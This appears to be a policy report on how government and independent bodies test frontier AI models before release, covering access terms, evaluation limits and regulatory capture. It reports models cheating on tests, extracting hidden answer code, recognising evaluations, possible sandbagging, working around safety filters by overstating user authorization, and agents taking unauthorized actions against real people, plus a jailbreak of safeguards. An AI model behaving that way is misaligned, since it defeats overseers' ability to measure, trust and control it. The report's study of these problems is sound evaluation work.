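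The institutes then tested American models for comparison, with system-level safeguards switched off, an option ordinary customers don't have. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. But it never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models managed it on an average of 20. Its score evidently reflects partial progress, so someone worried about actual break-ins would care more about its failure to run code.

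On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models completed it six and seven times. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would still succeed at most once in about 15 percent of such tests.

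Finally, the institutes put the models on a single scale of hacking ability, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead has about a 91 percent chance (10 to 1), and one 200 points ahead has about a 76 percent chance. Kimi K3's position on this scale is especially uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

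The institutes published their findings on July 23, a week after Kimi K3 came out and four days before Moonshot was due to release its weights. They concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. They also noted that their test network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and its builders had deliberately left a path through it.

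The limit of 100 million tokens also affects the result, and a determined attacker might use more. UK AISI has found that letting AI agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving.

The developer of an unreleased American model would supply it under its agreement and could fix problems before release. The institutes would have more time to influence the model, but the developer would have more say over the terms.

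### What the institutes have published

The two institutes also tested American models together in 2024, before release. Their report on OpenAI's o1 came out on December 18, about two weeks after the model did. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 percent and the best of several earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved 35 percent, a difference of only four challenges. Even in the case most favorable to o1, where it solved everything the next-best model did plus four more, two equally able models would produce a result that lopsided in o1's favor about one time in 16.

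Since the June 2025 reorganization, CAISI's public assessments have concentrated on Chinese models, and the individual models in NIST's notices come from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it has evidently kept most of its results private. There are innocent reasons for this, since assessing foreign models is one of its duties and a report on an unreleased American model could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Still, the public mostly sees the evaluations that require the least cooperation from developers.

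In its July 2026 assessment, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. It was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 may also be harder to hijack or trick into misbehaving than other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST cautions that anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can get around its safeguards.

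That month, UK AISI published its own comparison of open and closed models' hacking ability. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI's four-month estimate for GLM-5.2 falls within UK AISI's newer range. This agreement is reassuring, but the two institutes work closely together and may share the same mistakes.

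Another July report from UK AISI found that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. Cheating makes these scores less reliable because a model that finds an unintended shortcut can get credit for a skill it doesn't have. Evaluators therefore have to read records of what the model did as well as count its successes.

### The terms of Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, moved part of frontier testing from the Commerce Department to the national security agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI hacking abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered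 frontier model". NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

The order describes a voluntary process with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
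4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company plans to give the model to selected banks and hospitals on September 1 and to everyone on October 1, the government's early access could start on August 2.

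The order also bars reading these provisions as creating a mandatory license or requiring permission to release a model. That clause was a late addition. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Trump pulled an earlier draft hours before a planned signing in May over concerns that it could slow American companies. That draft set a 90-day early access period.

The NSA helps set the threshold, and its director then applies it. The wording could also be read as letting the director make the final decision on the threshold. If the agency had more covered models than it could test, it could reduce its workload by raising the threshold, and few outsiders would notice because the benchmark is classified. The NSA also hacks foreign computer systems, so a model that is good at hacking could be useful to it as well as dangerous.

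One argument for giving both jobs to the NSA is that few other agencies have the expertise to judge whether a model's hacking skills are new. A wrong decision also matters less when the next step is voluntary. But it would take few resources to have a second agency check a sample of the decisions, including decisions that a model was not covered.

Rosen and O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, welcomed the order in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* but collected several criticisms from colleagues and added their own. The order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall below the threshold. It gives outside evaluators no apparent role, although the government may not have enough testers of its own. Developers may also keep their strongest models for internal use, where a process built around release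 could miss them.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but still had not published it in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release it. The framework does not restrict open models after their release, so it would do little about a model like Kimi K3.

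### Why Anthropic suspended two models

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger power when the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models. Anthropic then shut off access to both for everyone.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

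The Commerce Department's order of June 12 barred foreign nationals from using the models, whether inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so complying meant cutting off all users. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

Anthropic argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but this also means harmless requests are refused more often.

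If those tests are right, the bypass showed a flaw in the safeguards but little added danger. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but the public knows of that verdict only from the company. It is also unclear from Anthropic's account whether anyone in government had compared Fable 5 with weaker models before the order was issued. A published government test could have helped settle whether the order was justified.

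OpenAI soon had a similar experience on a smaller scale. On June 26 it gave its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of trusted partners, at what it said was the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the two episodes make the new framework voluntary "in name only". The center is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

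Its argument is persuasive about incentives but weaker about law. No company needs a license, and OpenAI could have refused. But any developer now has to consider that the Commerce Department might use export controls against it. This gives the government some of the leverage it has when it buys weapons, and may make companies more willing to hand over models for testing. However, political officials control that leverage, and they can use it even if neither CAISI nor the NSA has found anything wrong with a model.

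Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, assign its own staff to work alongside government testers, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for the testers' research. This help could matter a great deal to an institute as small as CAISSI, but it would also make the institute partly dependent on a company it evaluates.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

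UK AISI began testing frontier models in November 2023. Its US counterpart, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, and UK AISI's budget is about eight times that, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British institute therefore has the larger budget, at roughly $80 million, even though most leading developers are American.

UK AISI is part of a government department and has no statute of its own, so it can't compel a company to provide a model. Its reputation seems to help it get access. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release in April 2026, the institute was the only non-American body to get access to judge the model's safety, according to the think tank CEPA. Within a week, the institute had published a warning about the model's hacking abilities.

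Conner's open questions about the American framework include whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain could lose its early access to American models even with no change in its own policy or in the developers' willingness to cooperate.

UK AISI publishes far more about American models than CAISSI does, and some of its findings are unflattering. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute has also disclosed a failure of its own, in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine hacking test. It later published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

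A report that a model is dangerously good at hacking can help its developer, because the same skills make the model valuable to customers who defend networks. Reports of disobedience or weak safeguards are therefore better evidence that an institute will publish findings that a developer dislikes. UK AISI has published both kinds of report, but outsiders can't tell how many other findings it has kept private.

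The institute also does research with the companies it tests. Its partnership with Google DeepMind provides for shared data and joint publications, and UK AISI now works more closely with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under wider agreements between those companies and the British government. In May 2026 it added a partnership with Microsoft. Joint research can teach evaluators where a model is likely to fail, but it also gives them colleagues, data and publications that they could lose if relations with a developer worsened. Graders in DARPA programs are in a similar position because they publish with the teams they grade.

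### The EU's power to demand access

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that neither CAISI nor UK AISI has, and the Commission exercises them through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if that information isn't enough to judge whether the developer is following the law, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model through its ordinary interface or other technical means, including source code.

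A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

The Act's obligations for developers of new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them did not begin until August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has therefore had little time to show how it will use its powers.

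The Act doesn't require the Office to test every frontier model or approve it before release. The Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 only on one of the two specified grounds, so an evaluation is closer to an inspection than to the Pentagon's compulsory test before full production. The Office also works for the body that decides on fines. A developer may therefore volunteer little beyond the answers it has to give, while it might show more to an institute that can't punish it.

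### The institutes compared

The table applies the five dimensions of separation to the three institutes and to the NSA's role under the executive order.

| Body | Answers to | Who pays | Who staffs it | What it may see | Who controls publication and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | NIST and the commerce secretary | US government, with some help from developers | Government staff, with experts from other agencies | What developers agree to share | The US government, which has no power to block a release through CAISSI |
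| UK AISI | British ministers | UK government | Its own technical staff, with research partners | What developers agree to share | UK AISI publishes often, but developers decide on release |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Commission staff and appointed experts | What the AI Act lets it demand | The Commission, which can fine developers and restrict models |
| NSA, under the order | The defense secretary and the president | US government | Its own staff, in consultation with other agencies | Covered models, if developers agree | The government controls the classified results, but the process is voluntary |

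All four are separate from developers in their management and most of their funding. They differ most in what they can examine and how they can act on what they find. UK AISI's larger budget lets it run more tests, but would not give it access if a developer stopped sharing models. The AI Office could still demand access if the developer wanted to sell the model in Europe.

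## What must evaluators see, and what do they get to see?

A developer that lets an institute test an unreleased model still has to decide how much to show. It might only let testers type in requests and read the answers. It might also provide a version without safeguards, the model's training records, or desks in its offices. The director of the Pentagon's operational test office has a legal right to any department record the director considers necessary, but CAISI and UK AISI see only what developers agree to share.

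In the most basic arrangement, called black-box access, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers but can't see what happens in between. White-box access adds the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and its activations, the values it computes while working on an answer. Brundage and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for access to material around the model, such as source code, training data and the results of the company's own tests.

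| What the evaluator gets | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Does the product explain how to make a nerve agent when someone asks? | What could the model do for someone who got around its refusals? |
| Queries with safeguards removed | How well can the model write an exploit? | How hard is it to get around the safeguards that customers face? |
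| The model's written reasoning | Did the model solve the task or find the answer key? | Did the model leave part of its reasoning unwritten? |
| Fine-tuning (extra training on examples the evaluator picks) | Can a little training undo the safeguards or bring out a hidden skill? | Would the model misbehave without that training? |
| Weights and internal activity | Does something inside the model change when it meets a test? | Which documents did the developer train it on? |
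| Training data and company records | Has the model misbehaved in the company's own use? | How would it behave in a situation nobody has recorded? |
| Staff interviews | Do engineers follow the written safety procedures? | Exactly how much does AI speed up their work? |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit. Such access gives direct evidence about a particular system, works on any kind of model, and lets evaluators repeat requests easily. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that rigorous audits need more than this, and newer models have strengthened their case.

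Developers already provide some of the intermediate levels of access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that outside evaluators tested versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, though Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, and let it read the model's raw reasoning.

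That evaluation, by METR (2026), shows how little an evaluator can learn from a list of passes and failures. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an error range from 13 to 11,400. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable, but an evaluator who saw only which tasks the model had passed might have reported the highest one.

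### Looking for a rare failure

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks. The chance of seeing this at least once in 1,000 tests is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. An evaluator needs about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance. If people give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will do something dangerous about 1,000 times a day.

The same arithmetic limits what evaluators can conclude from a clean result. If an evaluator runs *n* tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95 percent confidence). A thousand clean tests therefore suggest only that the model fails on fewer than about one in 333 tasks.

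Access therefore includes time and money. Suppose each test takes the model an hour and costs $20, and the evaluator can run 100 at once. Thirty thousand tests would cost $600,000 and take twelve and a half days without a break. An evaluator with three days could finish 7,200 of them and would have about an even chance of seeing the failure. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use. If the model fails only on tasks that last a week, no number of hour-long tests will reveal it.

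Company records can show evaluators problems that are too rare to find easily in their own tests. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and some even rarer problems occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it monitored. An outside evaluator who ran 1,000 similar tasks would have had less than a 10 percent chance of seeing one.

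Evaluators also have to decide how much computing power to allow for each attempt. Because models can look less capable on a small budget, UK AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A bigger budget doesn't always help much. In a November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget at the time, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. An evaluator needs enough computing power to find out where the gains stop. UK AISI has also released a tool that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise.

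### When the model recognizes the test

More tests help only if the model behaves the same way in them as in real use. Recent models can often tell when someone is testing them. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognize its tests fairly easily, and later saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about the evaluation environment. The results of black-box audits are therefore no longer "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", a strength that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* attributed to them.

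Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 percent of real tasks, but it recognizes 95 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing would be only 1 in 2,000. A thousand tests would then have about a 39 percent chance of showing at least one failure, whereas they would show about ten if the model behaved as it does in real tasks. If the model recognized every test, no number of queries would reveal the problem. This could happen without deliberate deception, since training may have rewarded good behavior in situations that look like tests.

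UK AISI has begun to measure the problem directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They tested whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use.

Reading a model's reasoning helps if the model writes down that it suspects a test. But Apollo Research, another organization that evaluates models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The newer model may recognize fewer tests, or it may recognize them without writing it down. Reasoning may also be becoming less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its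 best models at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor.

METR's check on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much an evaluator may have to take on trust. METR examined the reasoning from 81 runs and found no sign that the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming to hide its abilities. By the calculation above, that result is compatible with sandbagging in as many as 1 run in 27, even if METR's methods would have caught every case. The reasoning is also weaker evidence if OpenAI trained the model to hide such thoughts. OpenAI said it had applied no direct training pressure of that kind, and METR assumed this was true without checking, which would have required training records.

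With white-box access, an evaluator could also look for hidden behavior by finding internal activity that accompanies recognizing a test, suppressing it, and seeing whether the model behaves worse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that white-box methods have been the most useful for finding harmful behavior and sandbagging in open models. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried them on a closed model. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes analyses of the model's internal activity, so at least one developer can already use a method that is unavailable to most outsiders.

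### Days of access

Many companies don't disclose how long outside testing lasted. miclchen collected the published figures from system cards and evaluators' reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and then checking some of the entries. The figures below for 2025 and 2026 are not strictly comparable because some count days of access and others count days of work.

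| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
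| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. Only the GPT-5 test comes close, since METR received its first version of the model four weeks before release. The window of up to 30 days in Executive Order 14409 would improve on the time given for most of these tests, if developers choose to offer it.

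A short access period limits which tests an evaluator can attempt. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, less than two weeks before the release. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give any formal assessment.

The model can also change during the test. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11, it learned that the second version was final. On November 12, it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. The evaluation nominally lasted two weeks, but METR collected its main results after the bug warning, which came two days before it sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

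Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version is also too late for some dangers. A company's staff may use a model internally for months before release, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors that use. Apollo cites a security incident that year that arose much earlier in development and involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Apollo stood to benefit from this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but a test just before release can't prevent harm that happens earlier.

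### Who approves the report?

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's posts before publication. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

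A pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 had better terms. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies could not veto the public report, which they saw a week before its planned publication. However, they could redact or anonymize information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could also leave the pilot without the public finding out.

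Government institutes disclose even less about their terms. In January 2026, a member of the British Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in writing that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested. Without knowing which models the institute tested, the public can't tell whether a model with no published results did well, did badly, or was never tested.

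### Working inside a developer

Some METR staff have also worked inside the companies. In March 2026, METR published the results of a staff member's three-week attempt to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with an employee of Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These were in the companies' monitoring, so outsiders who could only query a model would not have found them.

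METR ran a longer assessment at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

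METR's access to private documents gave it information that the public did not have. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

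Staff can explain what the records leave out, but they may misjudge their own work. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that a survey of model use that Anthropic cited provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticized the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

In October, Anthropic announced that METR's team would have company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that Anthropic gave up any veto over publication but could require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

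For the assessment it published in November, METR says Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions freely and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know which important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment about what it shows.

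### Why developers hold back

A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without paying and remove its safeguards. Test results can also be dangerous, since a record of a model successfully planning an attack is partly a set of instructions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that details of a company's computing power and training would be useful to its competitors. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that adversaries could manipulate a model or turn it into a weapon.

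Each outside evaluator is another possible target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators also need to protect their questions, because a developer that kept them could train its next model on them. When OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning, the connection came with no guarantee that OpenAI would not keep the data.

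One proposal is a secure enclave, a locked-down computer that neither side fully controls. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the tests, and only results both have agreed on can leave. If the enclave works, the evaluator never gets a copy of the weights and the developer never sees the tests. Limiting how much data can leave each day slows theft of the weights. If the weights take up a terabyte and the limit is a gigabyte a day, copying them through the permitted channel would take about 1,000 days.

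This works well for a fixed set of questions but less well for an investigation. An evaluator who sees something odd will want to look at records or internal activity that nobody thought to include in the agreement. The evaluator must also confirm that the enclave holds the same model customers get. Brundage and colleagues mention that it is difficult to detect changes such as quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save computing power.

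On-site testing is more flexible because evaluators can investigate unexpected results on the developer's own machines. The model weights also never leave the building. But the developer controls the building, and its staff may be able to see what the evaluators are looking at.

The amount of protection should depend on the type of access. RUSI (2026) used workshops to produce a matrix of access types, their risks, and ways to reduce those risks. Sending a model ordinary requests exposes little that a customer couldn't see, so it needs much less security than handling the weights. The risk of weight theft is therefore a good reason to refuse an evaluator a copy of the model, but it does little to justify allowing only three days of queries.

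### Access as a favor

Better security doesn't help an evaluator if the developer no longer wants to give it access. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that UK AISI, which had early access to Anthropic's first Mythos model in April 2026, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test runs from July 25 to 28. The agents involved ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

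Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting UK AISI test it first. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern in the British government. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and that similar American organizations still had access. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a second model and that OpenAI would also withhold a new one.

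The timing suggests retaliation for an embarrassing report but doesn't prove it. IT Pro describes fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers, and such a trend would also explain why American testers kept their access. The unpublished US testing framework may also discourage sharing with foreign governments.

METR's experience at Anthropic suggests the opposite. In May 2026, METR wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and three months later METR's staff were working inside the company. A developer may value a critic whose approval the public would take seriously.

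But an evaluator can soften a report without receiving a threat. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected its four-company pilot, including the option to leave silently and how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings. Outsiders can't tell whether that was good editorial judgment or excessive caution.

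Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank can't remove its examiners after a bad report. In Britain, Narayan has defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law on pre-release testing.

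## How do government evaluators lose their independence?

A developer can cut off access for an evaluator that depends on its permission. A government evaluator also has superiors who can replace its director, shrink its budget or stop its reports. Even without pressure from anyone, its staff may gradually start to see problems as developers do. Social scientists use the term capture when an evaluator or regulator puts the interests of those it judges, or of its political superiors, ahead of the public's.

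### How capture works

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that companies have more at stake in a rule than individual members of the public, and so more reason to pay attention to it. Suppose that each year a rule costs 200 million people $1 each and gives five companies $40 million each. Few people would spend a day fighting over a dollar, but each company can pay for lobbyists and lawyers and still come out far ahead. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed US airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since Congress created it in 1938.

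If every rule that a company likes counts as regulatory capture, the theory can't be disproved. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), therefore set a higher standard of proof. They say that anyone who alleges capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to cause it. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefits of regulation.

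If an institute reports that a model is safe and the developer is pleased, that doesn't show the institute has lost its independence, because the model may be safe. It would be much stronger evidence if the institute had called the model dangerous in a draft, then called it safe in the final report after the developer asked for a change, without running any new tests.

Carpenter and Moss's definition covers only pressure from industry. An evaluator can also bend to a minister, and that accusation needs the same kind of proof. Evaluators can lose their independence by several routes:

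| Route | How it can weaken an evaluator |
|---|---|
| Information | The evaluator relies on the developer's data and sees what the developer chooses to show |
| Job moves | Staff used to work for a developer, or hope to |
| Shared outlook | Staff adopt the assumptions of the developers they talk to and admire |
| Budgets | Superiors cut the money for testing, as happened to DOT&E in 2025 |
| Appointments | Superiors pick a compliant director, dismiss a difficult one or leave the post empty |
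| Delegation | The developer's own employees do some of the checking |
| Secrecy | Outsiders can't distinguish a suppressed finding from a test that found nothing |

A shared outlook is the hardest of these to detect, because regulators influenced by it may sincerely believe they are serving the public and may leave no incriminating records. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak called this influence cultural capture. He argued that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, look up to or know socially.

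### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors. It told the Atomic Energy Commission, which already ran the country's nuclear weapons program, both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. In 1961 the commission stopped having its regulatory staff report to the manager who ran its development work. But both groups still answered to the same five commissioners, and the development side kept control of most research on reactor safety. The staff who licensed reactors therefore depended on the people promoting reactors for much of their evidence.

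The commission also withheld some alarming results. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated that the worst accident at a reactor might kill 3,400 people. When the laboratory updated the study for larger reactors in 1964 and 1965, the worst case rose to as many as 45,000 deaths. These figures described an extreme accident, and nobody could say how unlikely it was, so the public could well have misunderstood them. The commission did not publish the update, and it released the papers only in 1973, under threat of a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

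A bigger dispute concerned emergency cooling. A reactor's fuel stays hot enough to melt even after the reactor shuts down, so if a pipe breaks and the normal cooling water escapes, a backup system has to flood the core. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested such a system on a model core nine inches long. Steam pressure kept the backup water out of the core, and about 90 percent of it escaped through the broken pipe. The model was too small to show what would happen in a full-size reactor, but the commission had been licensing reactors on the assumption that the backup would work.

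The commission issued interim safety rules and then held public hearings for about a year and a half. Some of its own researchers testified that they doubted the computer models behind the rules, and internal documents showed that others did too. Milton Shaw, the head of reactor development, had prioritized a new type of reactor over safety research on existing ones. In 1973 the commission's chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw, who resigned. The final rules were somewhat stricter, lowering the maximum temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

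Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection, and a separate agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over development. The NRC also got its own research office, so regulators no longer had to ask a developer to investigate its own designs.

Separation improved the research, but the NRC inherited much of its staff, and probably many of their habits, from the old commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. In 1977, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling, much as operators later did at Three Mile Island. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had effectively warned other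 plants.

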